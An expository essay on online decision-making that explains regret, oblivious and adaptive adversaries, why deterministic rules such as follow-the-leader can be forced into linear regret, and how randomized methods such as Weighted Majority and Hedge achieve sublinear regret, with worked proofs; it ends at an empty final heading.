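# Why randomization is necessary against adaptive adversaries in online decision-making

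## The repeated game, regret and the adversary

Online decision-making, a subject in computer science and game theory, is the study of repeated choices in which the decision-maker must commit each time before seeing how the options turn out. Examples include a driver picking a route to work every morning, an investor picking a stock, and a wireless device picking a channel that may be busy. The theory lets an adversary set the outcomes, possibly with the sole aim of making the decision-maker do badly, whereas a statistician would usually assume that the outcomes are drawn from a fixed distribution and try to estimate it.

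A decision-maker who follows a deterministic rule that the adversary knows can lose every round, even when one of the options would have been a good choice throughout. Choosing at random, with suitable probabilities, can bring the decision-maker close to the performance of that option. Both proofs depend on exactly what the adversary knows and when, so the rules of the game must be stated precisely.

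### A round of the game

The game lasts $T$ rounds, and the decision-maker has the same $K$ actions open in each of them. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, sets out a round in four steps:

1. The adversary chooses a loss for every action.
2. The decision-maker chooses an action.
3. The decision-maker pays the loss of that action.
4. The decision-maker sees the losses of all $K$ actions.

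A loss here is a number between 0 and 1. Many papers call the actions "experts", after the case in which the decision-maker follows one of several forecasters each day. If a wrong forecast has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, the total loss is the number of mistakes.

The fourth step is an assumption that holds for the investor, who buys one stock but can look up the price of every other stock in the evening, and not for the driver, who finds out only how long the chosen route took. The driver's version of the problem, called "bandit" feedback, is harder.

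### Regret

A total loss means little on its own. Losing 400 in 1,000 rounds is dreadful if some action would have lost 10, and rather good if every action would have lost at least 500. The usual yardstick is therefore regret, the decision-maker's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight:

$$R_T=\big[\ell_1(a_1)+\dots+\ell_T(a_T)\big]-\min_{1\le i\le K}\big[\ell_1(i)+\dots+\ell_T(i)\big]$$

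Here $a_t$ is the action played in round $t$ and $\ell_t(i)$ is the loss of action $i$ in that round. A game of five rounds with two actions, A and B, might go like this:

| Round | Loss of A | Loss of B | Action played | Loss paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | B | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | A | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | A | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 |
| Total | 1.5 | 3 | | 2.5 |

The best single action is A, with a total loss of 1.5, so the regret is 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, or 0.2 per round. Regret can also be negative, because the decision-maker can switch actions while the benchmark is a single fixed action. Playing A, B, A, B, B against the same losses would have given a total loss of 1 and a regret of −0.5.

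Blum and Mansour, in *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, motivate the definition with a client who buys a sophisticated algorithm, runs it for a while, then complains that a simple alternative would have had a much lower loss. Low regret rules out that complaint for the simplest alternatives, which repeat one action in every round. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces the idea of regret to 1951 and the statistician Leonard Savage, who disliked the word "regret" because he found it too charged with emotion. In 1957, James Hannan applied the idea to repeated games, with a randomized algorithm whose expected regret per round goes to zero.

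The decision-maker is compared with a single action because nobody can match the best choice in every round, which in the table (A, B, A, B, A) would have had zero loss. Blum and Mansour prove this with an adversary that, in each round, gives a loss of 0 to the action the decision-maker is least likely to play and a loss of 1 to all the others. The least likely of $K$ actions has a probability of at most $1/K$, so the decision-maker loses at least $1-1/K$ per round on average, while the best sequence of actions loses nothing. With ten actions, the decision-maker loses in at least 90% of rounds on average, even when randomizing.

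The adversary can do this without knowing the rule. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) gives a simpler example, in which a coin toss decides each round which of two actions is good. Nobody can guess right more than half the time on average, while the best sequence of actions is right every time. But the best *single* action is also wrong in about half the rounds, so the guesser does only slightly worse than it.

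Orabona gives a more positive reason for the benchmark. If outcomes were drawn from a fixed distribution, the best policy would be to make the same choice every round, so that choice would be a natural benchmark. Regret uses the same comparison without assuming a fixed distribution. Orabona concedes that for arbitrary outcomes it is no longer clear that a single choice is a good benchmark. This matters in practice because low regret is only a relative guarantee, and if every action loses half the time, a decision-maker with zero regret does too.

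Whether regret is acceptable depends on how it grows with the number of rounds, $T$. No loss exceeds 1, so regret can never exceed $T$, and linear regret (regret that grows in proportion to $T$) is the worst possible, up to a constant factor. If regret is always a tenth of $T$, the decision-maker is 1,000 behind after 10,000 rounds and 100,000 behind after a million, so the average shortfall stays at 0.1 per round despite the extra experience. If regret is $\sqrt{T}$, the decision-maker is 100 behind after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 behind after a million, so the average shortfall drops from 0.01 to 0.001 per round.

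Regret of this second kind is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than $T$, and Orabona defines winning the game as achieving it. Rules that do so are called "no-regret" rules, which is slightly misleading because their total regret may keep growing. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* calls an average regret that stays above some constant "an epic fail".

### Matching pennies and mixed strategies

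Random choice is useful even in a game of one round. In matching pennies, two players simultaneously lay down a coin each, heads or tails up. Suppose the decision-maker loses 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ, so the adversary wants a match. Whether the decision-maker settles on heads or tails, an adversary who knows the choice can match it and make the decision-maker lose 1. If the decision-maker instead knew the adversary's choice, the decision-maker would lose nothing.

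Moving first can never help in a zero-sum game, where each player's gain is the other's loss. Roth's *Learning in Games (and Games in Learning)* gives the intuition that the first mover reveals information without restricting the opponent's options. In matching pennies, a player who moves first without randomizing loses the whole stake.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, from which the decision-maker draws the action to play. Suppose the decision-maker shows heads with probability $p$, and the adversary knows $p$ but has not seen the coin. The expected loss is $p$ if the adversary shows heads and $1-p$ if it shows tails. The adversary will pick whichever is larger, so a decision-maker who shows heads 70% of the time has an expected loss of 0.7. The decision-maker minimizes this worst-case loss by choosing $p=1/2$, which makes the expected loss $1/2$ whichever side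 the adversary shows.

The decision-maker cannot guarantee an expected loss below $1/2$, because the adversary can also toss a fair coin, which gives every choice an expected loss of $1/2$. The value of the game is therefore $1/2$, since the decision-maker can guarantee losing no more than that on average and the adversary can guarantee that the decision-maker loses no less. When both players may randomize, going first is no longer a disadvantage, so the decision-maker can announce the fair-coin strategy in advance without doing any worse. Roth proves that the same holds for every zero-sum game with finitely many actions, a result known as the minimax theorem.

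Over $T$ rounds, a decision-maker who tosses a fair coin each time has an expected total loss of exactly $T/2$, whatever the adversary does. This prevents the adversary from outguessing the decision-maker, but it does not keep regret low. If the adversary shows heads in every round, always playing tails would have given zero loss, so the coin-tosser's expected regret is $T/2$, which is linear in $T$. To keep regret low, the decision-maker must also adjust the probabilities in response to past losses.

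With more actions the arithmetic is the same. If $p_t(i)$ is the probability of playing action $i$ in round $t$, the expected loss in that round is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i)$$

For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on actions with losses of 1, 0 and 0.5 give an expected loss of 0.5 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6. Blum and Mansour, like Roth, define the decision-maker's loss in a round as this average. The actual loss also depends on luck, but over a long game the luck mostly cancels out. In 10,000 rounds of matching pennies with a fair coin, the expected total loss is 5,000 and the standard deviation is only 50.

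### What the adversary knows

Two kinds of adversary appear in most of the theorems, and both know the decision-maker's rule. An *oblivious* adversary fixes the losses for all $T$ rounds before the first round. An *adaptive* adversary chooses the losses of round $t$ after seeing the actions of rounds 1 to $t-1$. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) makes the same distinction. Neither adversary sees the action drawn in round $t$ before setting that round's losses.

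The spam filter in *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (Sridharan, 2012) is a typical case for the adaptive model because spammers watch how the filter behaves and change their messages to get past it. An adaptive adversary need not be malicious. Slivkins also counts website users who slowly get used to a new layout and bidders who learn how an auction sets its reserve price.

Despite the name, an oblivious adversary may know a great deal. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) gives an example in which a forecaster uses random draws to predict a series of yes-or-no events. The adversary takes a description of the forecaster's method and simulates the whole game beforehand, replacing each random prediction with its average. It then plays the outcomes from that simulation in the real game. These outcomes are closely tailored to the method but independent of every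 draw the forecaster then makes.

A deterministic rule chooses its next action entirely from what the decision-maker has observed so far. The adversary can therefore work out each action in advance by simulating the rule. Watching the game adds no information, so an oblivious adversary is as strong as an adaptive one. The difference between them matters only when the decision-maker randomizes.

A decision-maker who reuses the same randomness can lose much more to an adaptive adversary than to an oblivious one. For example, a decision-maker might play 100 rounds of matching pennies by tossing one fair coin before the game and showing the result in every round. An oblivious adversary has to fix all 100 choices without knowing how the coin fell, so the expected loss is 50. An adaptive adversary has an even chance of winning round 1, sees the coin, and wins the other 99 rounds, so the expected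 loss is 99.5. If the decision-maker instead makes an independent toss in each round, the expected loss is 50 against either adversary.

An adversary may have the source code and compute the exact probability of every action in the coming round (the current mixed strategy) without knowing which action will be drawn. Belmega, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Online Convex Optimization and No-Regret Learning*, allow for such a "near-omniscient" adversary. They note that if the adversary could also foresee the draw, the decision-maker would be in the same position as someone using a deterministic rule. A computer program can end up in this position by accident, because most software "random" numbers come from a formula and a starting value called a seed. An adversary who has both can predict every draw.

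The same distinction explains why textbooks order the moves differently. In Slivkins's protocol, the adversary sets the losses before the decision-maker acts, while in Roth's, the decision-maker picks the probabilities first and the adversary sees them before setting the losses. The two orders are equivalent for an adaptive adversary who knows the decision-maker's rule, because the rule and the history determine the probabilities. The action drawn from them must stay hidden until the losses are fixed, since an adversary who sees it can easily force linear regret, as *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* (2020) points out.

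As long as the current draw stays hidden and regret is defined as above, the adversary often gains little from watching past draws. *Online Non-Convex Learning* (2019) proves that, for a family of rules that add random noise to past losses, a regret bound against oblivious adversaries carries over to adaptive ones. But adaptivity can still help when the adversary chooses the round $\tau$ at which the game stops. *Optimal anytime regret with two experts* finds that an adaptive adversary can force regret of order $\sqrt{\tau\log\log\tau}$ in this setting, while the best bound against an oblivious one is of order $\sqrt{\tau}$. The extra factor grows so slowly that it hardly matters in practice.

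### The benchmark when losses react

An adaptive adversary complicates the definition of regret. Because the losses depend on past actions, "the best single action in hindsight" becomes ambiguous. Slivkins describes an adversary who makes action 2 look much better whenever the decision-maker keeps playing action 1, though action 1 might have looked better had the decision-maker kept playing action 2.

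The standard solution is to compare with the *best-observed* action, the one with the lowest total in the losses that actually occurred. The formula for regret is unchanged, and we can compute the benchmark from the observed losses, as in the five-round table. But this benchmark doesn't account for the fact that a different choice would have produced different losses. Slivkins gives the example of a shop whose pricing algorithm offers a discount on a new product. People buy it, grow to like it and tell their friends, and later more of them are willing to pay full price. The best-observed benchmark then counts these later sales in the total for charging full price throughout, even though they happened only because of the discount.

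Slivkins accepts that guarantees of this kind are not always satisfactory but defends them on three grounds. They can be interpreted literally when the decision-maker's actions hardly change the total loss of the best action, they are essential in the theory of repeated games, and they often follow from the analysis of an oblivious adversary with little extra work. The alternative is *policy regret*, which compares the decision-maker's loss with the loss it would have incurred by playing one action throughout, taking into account how the adversary would have reacted. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (2014) mentions policy regret as another definition for adaptive adversaries.

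## Proof that every deterministic rule can be beaten

The obvious way to use past losses is follow-the-leader, which plays the action with the lowest total loss so far. It does well when the losses come from a fixed distribution, since the action with the best record then tends to be the best one. But an adversary can make it lose almost every round with a simple pattern of losses.

### Follow-the-leader on an alternating sequence

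Kalai and Vempala (2004), in *Efficient Algorithms for Online Decision Problems*, give an example with two actions, A and B. In round 1, A loses 0 and B loses 1/2. After that, one action loses 1 and the other loses 0, and they take turns, starting with A. The first six rounds look like this:

| Round | Total of A before the round | Total of B before the round | Leader | Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss paid |
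|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | tie | 0 | 0.5 | 0 or 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.5 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.5 | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The example works because the half point in round 1 puts A ahead by 0.5, so follow-the-leader plays A in round 2. A then loses 1 and falls 0.5 behind, so follow-the-leader switches to B in round 3, when B loses. From round 2 onwards, the leader starts each round exactly half a point ahead and then takes that round's loss.

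Over 101 rounds, the decision-maker loses 1 in each of the last 100 rounds, plus perhaps half a point in the first. A loses a total of 50, 1 in each even round, and B loses 50.5. The regret is therefore at least 50. Over 1,001 rounds it is at least 500, so the average regret stays at about half a point per round. A decision-maker who ignored the record and tossed a coin in every round would lose 50.25 on average over the 101 rounds, about half as much as the deterministic one.

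Kalai and Vempala also observe that the regret of follow-the-leader is at most the number of times the leader changes. The rule therefore has low regret if one action takes the lead and keeps it. In the alternating sequence, the leader changes after every round from the second on.

The example gets worse for the decision-maker with more actions. With three actions, A, B and C, the first-round losses could be 0, 1/3 and 2/3, after which the actions take turns losing 1, in that order. The leader is again always the next to lose, so after 301 rounds the decision-maker has lost at least 300, while the best action has lost 100.

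### The general theorem

Every deterministic rule can be beaten, not only follow-the-leader. Slivkins states that for every deterministic rule with $K$ actions, there is a sequence of losses of 0 or 1 on which the decision-maker's total loss over $T$ rounds is $T$, while some action's total loss is at most $T/K$.

The proof is short. In each round, the adversary works out which action the rule will pick, gives that action a loss of 1 and gives all the others a loss of 0. The decision-maker then loses 1 in every round, or $T$ in total. Exactly one action has a loss of 1 in each round, so the total losses of the $K$ actions add up to $T$ as well. Their average is $T/K$, and the lowest of them can't be above the average. Hence

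$$R_T\ \ge\ T-\frac{T}{K}=\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)T$$

which is linear in $T$. With ten actions and 1,000 rounds, the decision-maker loses all 1,000 while at least one action loses no more than 100.

To force high regret, this adversary must keep the total loss of some single action low, so it penalizes only the action that the decision-maker is about to play. Blum and Mansour's adversary does nearly the opposite. It penalizes all actions but one in each round, so every single action has a high total loss in hindsight.

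Belmega and colleagues instead observe that some action must have been played in at most half of the rounds. That action escaped the loss in the remaining rounds, so the regret is at least $T/2$. This matches the previous bound for two actions but is weaker for more than two. The argument is easy enough that Kesselheim and Heuser (2026) set the two-action case as a tutorial exercise in *Algorithms and Uncertainty*.

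The adversary in this proof can simulate the rule and write down the complete table of losses before the game starts, so it doesn't need to react to the decision-maker round by round. Slivkins therefore states the theorem for an oblivious adversary.

Each deterministic rule therefore fails in every round on at least one fixed table of losses, whether or not a malicious opponent chose the table. Which table works depends on the rule. A rule that plays B in even rounds and A in odd rounds loses nothing on Kalai and Vempala's sequence, but a different table defeats it.

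### Some repairs that fail

A different way of breaking ties would change the total on the alternating sequence by at most half a point, because that sequence has a tie only in round 1.

Forgetting old losses to react faster does not help either. Suppose the rule picks the action with the smaller total loss over the last three rounds and plays A if the actions are tied. Against the adversary from the proof, the decision-maker plays A and loses, then plays B and loses. The actions are now tied, so the decision-maker plays A again and loses. A now has two recent losses to B's one, so B is next. The decision-maker keeps alternating and incurs a loss of 1 in every round, while each action has a loss of 1 in only half of the rounds.

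Reacting more slowly doesn't help either. If the decision-maker switches only when the other action is at least ten points ahead, the adversary punishes A for ten rounds, then B for twenty, then A for twenty, and so on. The decision-maker switches less often but still loses every round, while each action still loses in only about half the rounds.

Making the rule too complicated for anyone to understand doesn't protect it, because the proof assumes only that the past determines the next action. A neural network with a billion parameters satisfies that condition if it always gives the same output for the same input. An adversary with a copy of the network can run it for $T$ rounds without understanding it.

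If the decision-maker also keeps the rule secret, the bad table still exists, but the adversary may be unable to find it. Secrecy can therefore help in practice, but only while the adversary doesn't know the rule, and the rule's past choices are evidence about how it works. In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon at Bell Labs built "mind reading machines" that played matching pennies against people. *A Tutorial on Online Supervised Learning with Applications to Node Classification* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2016) reports that, by some accounts, such a machine consistently predicted untrained players' choices better than chance, using only their earlier choices.

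A decision-maker could instead publish the rule but draw a secret random number before the game and use it in every round. This rule is no longer deterministic, but it has the same weakness as the coin that a player tosses once and reuses for 100 rounds. Kalai and Vempala warn that an adaptive adversary can force large regret on any algorithm that uses very little randomness, because the algorithm's choices in different rounds are so closely related.

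### Cover's theorem on predicting bits

The special case of two actions has long been studied as the problem of predicting a sequence of bits. In each round the decision-maker guesses whether the next bit will be 0 or 1, and a wrong guess adds 1 to the loss. The benchmark is the better of two constant predictions, always 0 or always 1. Shalev-Shwartz (2011), in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, describes an adversary who always reveals the opposite of the guess. Over $T$ rounds the decision-maker is wrong $T$ times, while the better constant prediction is wrong at most $T/2$ times because it matches at least half of the bits. Shalev-Shwartz calls this "Cover's impossibility result", after the information theorist Thomas Cover.

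For any deterministic predictor, exactly one of the $2^T$ sequences of $T$ bits makes every guess wrong, because each pattern of right and wrong guesses is produced by exactly one sequence. With 20 bits, that is one sequence in 1,048,576. The predictor is right about half the time on most sequences, so someone who tested it on random data would probably never see it fail completely. But an adversary who knows the rule can construct the failing sequence one bit at a time, in 20 steps.

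In 1965, Cover proved much more than the impossibility result. Rakhlin and Sridharan start from the fact that, averaged over all $2^T$ sequences, every predictor is wrong exactly half the time, because no method beats chance on fair coin tosses. A predictor that does better than chance on some sequences must therefore do worse on others. Cover asked which trade-offs are possible. Suppose we choose, for every sequence $y$, the error rate $\phi(y)$ that we want the predictor to have on it. Call $\phi$ stable if changing one bit of the sequence changes $\phi$ by at most $1/T$. Cover proved that, for a stable $\phi$, some randomized predictor has exactly these expected error rates if and only if the average of $\phi$ over all sequences is $1/2$.

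Rakhlin and Li (2015), in *Mathematics of Machine Learning*, give a proof that also constructs the predictor. Before round $t$, let $\Phi_t(0)$ be the average of $\phi$ over all sequences that start with the bits seen so far and continue with a 0, and let $\Phi_t(1)$ be the same average for those that continue with a 1. The decision-maker predicts 1 with probability

$$p_t=\frac12+\frac{T}{2}\big[\Phi_t(0)-\Phi_t(1)\big]$$

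Stability keeps the bracket between $-1/T$ and $1/T$, so $p_t$ is a valid probability. If the next bit turns out to be $y_t$, the probability of a mistake in that round, divided by $T$, works out as

$$\frac{1}{2T}+\Phi_t(y_t)-\frac{\Phi_t(0)+\Phi_t(1)}{2}$$

The last term is the average of $\phi$ before the bit appears, and $\Phi_t(y_t)$ is the average afterwards. When we add up all the rounds, the intermediate averages cancel, leaving $1/2$ plus $\phi(y)$ minus the overall average of $\phi$. The overall average is $1/2$, so the expected error rate is $\phi(y)$.

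A two-bit example illustrates the method. To stay close to the better constant prediction, we can set target error rates of 1/4 on the sequences 00 and 11 and 3/4 on 01 and 10. These rates average 1/2, and changing one bit changes the rate by 1/2, which stability allows. Under the formula, the predictor then guesses the first bit by a fair coin toss and guesses that the second bit will equal the first. On 00 it makes half a mistake on average, while the better constant prediction makes none. On 01 it makes one and a half on average, while the better constant prediction makes one. Its expected regret is half a mistake on every sequence, whereas a deterministic predictor has a regret of at least one on its worst sequence.

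For longer sequences, Rakhlin and Sridharan set $\phi$ to the frequency of the rarer bit plus a small term of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. If 30% of the bits are 1s, the randomized predictor is wrong about 30% of the time, even without knowing this proportion in advance. No deterministic method can do this, because each one is wrong on every bit of some sequence, while this $\phi$ is never much above 1/2.

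*On Prediction of Individual Sequences* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 1998) bounds the best possible worst-case regret in this game between $0.3535\sqrt{T}$ and $0.5\sqrt{T}$ for every $T$. It credits Cover with the exact asymptotic value, about $0.399\sqrt{T}$. Over 10,000 rounds, the best randomized predictor therefore makes about 40 more mistakes than the better constant prediction in the worst case, while any deterministic predictor makes at least 5,000 more.

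### What a deterministic majority vote can guarantee

Deterministic rules do better in one common version of the problem. Suppose $K$ forecasters each predict rain or no rain every day, and the decision-maker must do the same. The decision-maker may combine the forecasts instead of following a single forecaster. The adversary also has less freedom, since the weather is the same for everyone. If the decision-maker sides with the majority, the adversary can only make that prediction wrong by making most of the forecasters wrong too.

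Slivkins shows that if one of $K$ forecasters is perfect, a majority vote among those who have never been wrong makes at most $\log_2 K$ mistakes. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining forecasters, and the perfect one is never eliminated. With 1,000 forecasters, the vote makes at most nine mistakes, however long the game lasts.

If no forecaster is perfect, this vote soon has no forecasters left. The Weighted Majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published in 1994, reduces a forecaster's influence after a mistake instead of removing the forecaster. Every forecaster starts with a weight of 1. The decision-maker adds up the weights behind each answer and gives the answer with the larger total. The decision-maker then multiplies the weight of each forecaster who was wrong by $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance.

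Slivkins's proof tracks the total weight, which starts at $K$. Whenever the decision-maker is wrong, at least half of the weight was behind the wrong answer, so the total shrinks by a factor of $1-\epsilon/2$ or less. After $M$ such mistakes it is at most $K(1-\epsilon/2)^M$. If the best forecaster has made $m$ mistakes, that forecaster alone still has a weight of $(1-\epsilon)^m$, and the total cannot be smaller than this. So

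$$(1-\epsilon)^m\ \le\ K\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big)^M$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$M\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\epsilon}\,m+\frac{2}{\epsilon}\ln K$$

With ten forecasters, $\epsilon=0.1$ and a best forecaster who makes 100 mistakes, the decision-maker makes at most 268 mistakes. This is a useful guarantee over 1,000 days. But if the best forecaster makes 500 mistakes, the bound is useless because it exceeds the total number of days.

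Choosing a smaller $\epsilon$ brings the factor in front of $m$ closer to 2 but makes the second term larger. No deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below 2. With two forecasters, one who always predicts rain and one who never does, the adversary from Cover's game makes the decision-maker wrong $T$ times and the better forecaster wrong at most $T/2$ times. A factor of 2 also allows linear regret whenever the best forecaster keeps making mistakes at a steady rate. If that forecaster is wrong on 20% of days, the bound guarantees only that the decision-maker is wrong on at most about 40%.

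Voting works only when there is a shared outcome to predict, and many decisions don't have one. For example, a driver can't take the weighted majority of ten routes. Slivkins notes that in this general setting the factor cannot be better than $K$, because the adversary can assign a loss to the action the rule chooses and none to the others.

### Calibrated forecasts

The same weakness appears in a problem that has nothing to do with regret. A weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain every day is *calibrated* if the announced probabilities match the frequencies. Of the days with a forecast of 30%, for example, it should rain on about 30%. Foster and Hart (2023) measure the failure by the score

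$$C=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(c_t-\bar a(c_t)\big)^2$$

where $c_t$ is the forecast on day $t$ and $\bar a(c_t)$ is the fraction of rainy days among all the days with that same forecast. A calibrated forecaster has a score close to zero.

This is a weak requirement. Foster and Hart give the example of weather that alternates between rain and sun. Forecasting a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on sunny days gives a score of zero, but so does forecasting 50% every day, which doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

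Yet no deterministic forecaster can meet even this demand on every sequence. Suppose it rains exactly on the days when the forecast is below 50%. Then it rains on every day with a forecast of 30% and never on a day with a forecast of 70%. Each forecast differs from the frequency it should match by at least 50 percentage points, so the score never falls below 1/4. As before, anyone who knows the forecaster's method can compute this weather in advance.

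The question came from Bayesian statistics. In 1982, Philip Dawid showed that a coherent Bayesian forecaster, who starts from a probability distribution over all possible weather and updates it correctly, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Dawid doubted that any starting distribution would produce calibrated forecasts whatever the weather did, but he did not rule it out. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that none would. In Oakes's construction, the true chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it. For example, it is 80% after a forecast of 30%, and 30% after a forecast of 70%. Among the days with a given forecast, the frequency of rain then approaches a different number from the one forecast, so a perfectly coherent forecaster can still be badly calibrated.

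Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) proved that a forecaster who may randomize can make the announced probabilities and the observed frequencies as close as desired, on any sequence. An example near 50% shows part of the reason. Suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin each day to choose between announcing 49% and 51%. If the weather is settled before the toss, it cannot depend on which forecast the coin selects. So if it rains on half of all days, it will rain on about half of the days with each forecast, and both forecasts will be off by only about one point. If it rains more or less often, the forecaster has to move to other probabilities, and the full proof shows how to do so for every sequence.

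Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, note that several randomized methods reach a calibration error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. They prove that this rate is the best possible in general.

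## Proof that weighted random choice works: the Hedge algorithm

Follow-the-leader is predictable, and a fair coin ignores past losses. The Hedge algorithm avoids both problems by choosing an action at random, with higher probabilities for actions with lower past losses. Its expected regret over $T$ rounds with $K$ actions is at most $\sqrt{T\ln K/2}$, however the adversary sets the losses. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 107, or 0.01 per round. In the same game, the adversary from the previous section can force a regret of 9,000 on any deterministic rule.

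### The algorithm

Every action starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the decision-maker

1. draws an action, where the probability of each action is its share of the total weight;
2. sees the losses of all $K$ actions, and multiplies the weight of each action by $e^{-\eta\times\text{loss}}$.

The learning rate $\eta$ (eta) is a positive number that the decision-maker chooses before the game. If $\eta=0.1$, an action's weight falls by about 9.5% after a loss of 1 and stays the same after a loss of 0.

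Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the weight of an action depends only on its total loss. If $L_{t-1}(i)$ is the total loss of action $i$ before round $t$, the probability of playing it in round $t$ is

$$p_t(i)=\frac{e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(j)}}$$

With $\eta=0.1$, an action ten points behind the leader is 37% as likely to be chosen as the leader, and one fifty points behind is less than 1% as likely. Every action's probability stays above zero, so one that starts badly can recover.

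### From Weighted Majority to Hedge

Hedge grew out of the Weighted Majority algorithm, in which the decision-maker follows the forecast with more weight behind it. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, also describe a randomized version, in which the decision-maker picks one forecaster at random, with probability proportional to weight, and repeats its prediction.

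The advantage is clearest when the vote is close. Suppose 51% of the weight is behind rain and the day turns out dry. The deterministic decision-maker is certain to be wrong, while the randomized one is wrong with probability 0.51. Both then shrink the same 51% of the weight, so the randomized one learns as much with about half the expected mistakes.

Let $\beta$ be the factor that multiplies a forecaster's weight after a mistake, and let $m$ be the number of mistakes the best forecaster makes. Littlestone and Warmuth prove that the expected number of mistakes is at most

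$$\frac{m\ln(1/\beta)+\ln K}{1-\beta}$$

In the earlier example with ten forecasters, $\beta=0.9$ and a best forecaster who makes 100 mistakes, the randomized bound is 128. The deterministic bound was 268, or 250 with Littlestone and Warmuth's tighter formula. If the best forecaster makes 500 mistakes in 1,000 days, the randomized bound is 550, whereas the deterministic bound was larger than the number of days. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the factor in front of $m$ approaches 1 instead of the deterministic bound's 2, which makes sublinear regret possible.

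In *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1997) extended the method from yes-or-no predictions to any set of actions with losses between 0 and 1, and named the result Hedge. Hedge multiplies each weight by $\beta^{\text{loss}}$, the same update as above with $\beta=e^{-\eta}$.

Freund and Schapire's opening example is a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let some friends bet for him. Before each race, he divides a fixed sum among them according to how well they have done. He doesn't need to randomize because money can be split, and his loss is the average of the friends' losses, weighted by their shares. A driver can't take 60% of one route and 40% of another, so he has to choose a route at random with those probabilities. His expected loss is then the same weighted average.

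### The proof

The proof tracks the total weight of all the actions, as the proof for Weighted Majority did. A quantity that summarizes the state of the game like this is often called a potential function. The total weight shrinks quickly in rounds with a high expected loss, but it cannot fall below the weight of the best action, so there cannot be too many such rounds.

Let $W_t$ be the total weight after round $t$, so that $W_0=K$, and let $\hat\ell_t=\sum_i p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i)$ be the decision-maker's expected loss in round $t$.

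**Step 1: the change in one round.** Each action has a share $p_t(i)$ of the total weight before the round, and the update multiplies that share by $e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}$. Therefore

$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_t(i)\,e^{-\eta\ell_t(i)}$$

**Step 2: the link to the expected loss.** The right-hand side is the average of $e^{-\eta X}$, where $X$ is the loss of an action drawn from $p_t$. A result called Hoeffding's lemma bounds this average for any random $X$ between 0 and 1:

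$$\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\eta X}\big]\ \le\ -\eta\,\mathbb{E}[X]+\frac{\eta^2}{8}$$

To see why, treat the left-hand side as a function of $\eta$. At $\eta=0$ its value is 0 and its slope is $-\mathbb{E}[X]$. Its second derivative turns out to be the variance of $X$ under a reweighted set of probabilities. Since $X$ is never more than 1/2 away from the midpoint 1/2, that variance is at most 1/4. The function can therefore rise above the straight line $-\eta\,\mathbb{E}[X]$ by at most $\frac12\cdot\frac14\cdot\eta^2$, which is $\eta^2/8$. Applied to step 1, the lemma gives

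$$\ln\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}\ \le\ -\eta\,\hat\ell_t+\frac{\eta^2}{8}$$

**Step 3: all the rounds together.** When we add up these inequalities for $t=1,\dots,T$, the intermediate weights cancel:

$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0}\ \le\ -\eta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat\ell_t+\frac{\eta^2T}{8}$$

**Step 4: the floor.** Let $L^*$ be the total loss of the best single action. Its final weight is $e^{-\eta L^*}$, and the total weight cannot be smaller than that. Since $W_0=K$,

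$$\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0}\ \ge\ -\eta L^*-\ln K$$

**Step 5: the regret.** The lower bound in step 4 cannot exceed the upper bound in step 3. Rearranging and dividing by $\eta$ gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat\ell_t-L^*\ \le\ \frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}$$

**Step 6: the choice of $\eta$.** The right-hand side is smallest when its two terms are equal, which happens at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln K/T}$. The bound is then

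$$\sqrt{\frac{T\ln K}{2}}$$

*Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) credits this form of the theorem to a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. In *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, Seldin (2025) gives a proof that uses the simpler inequality $e^x\le 1+x+x^2/2$ for $x\le0$ instead of Hoeffding's lemma. The resulting bound is $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$, twice the one obtained with Hoeffding's lemma.

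The bound grows slowly with the number of actions. Over 10,000 rounds, it is 107 for ten actions and 263 for a million. For two actions it is about $0.589\sqrt T$, about 1.5 times Cover's optimum of $0.399\sqrt T$ for predicting bits. No algorithm can improve on the growth rate $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ in general.

### Hedge on the alternating sequence

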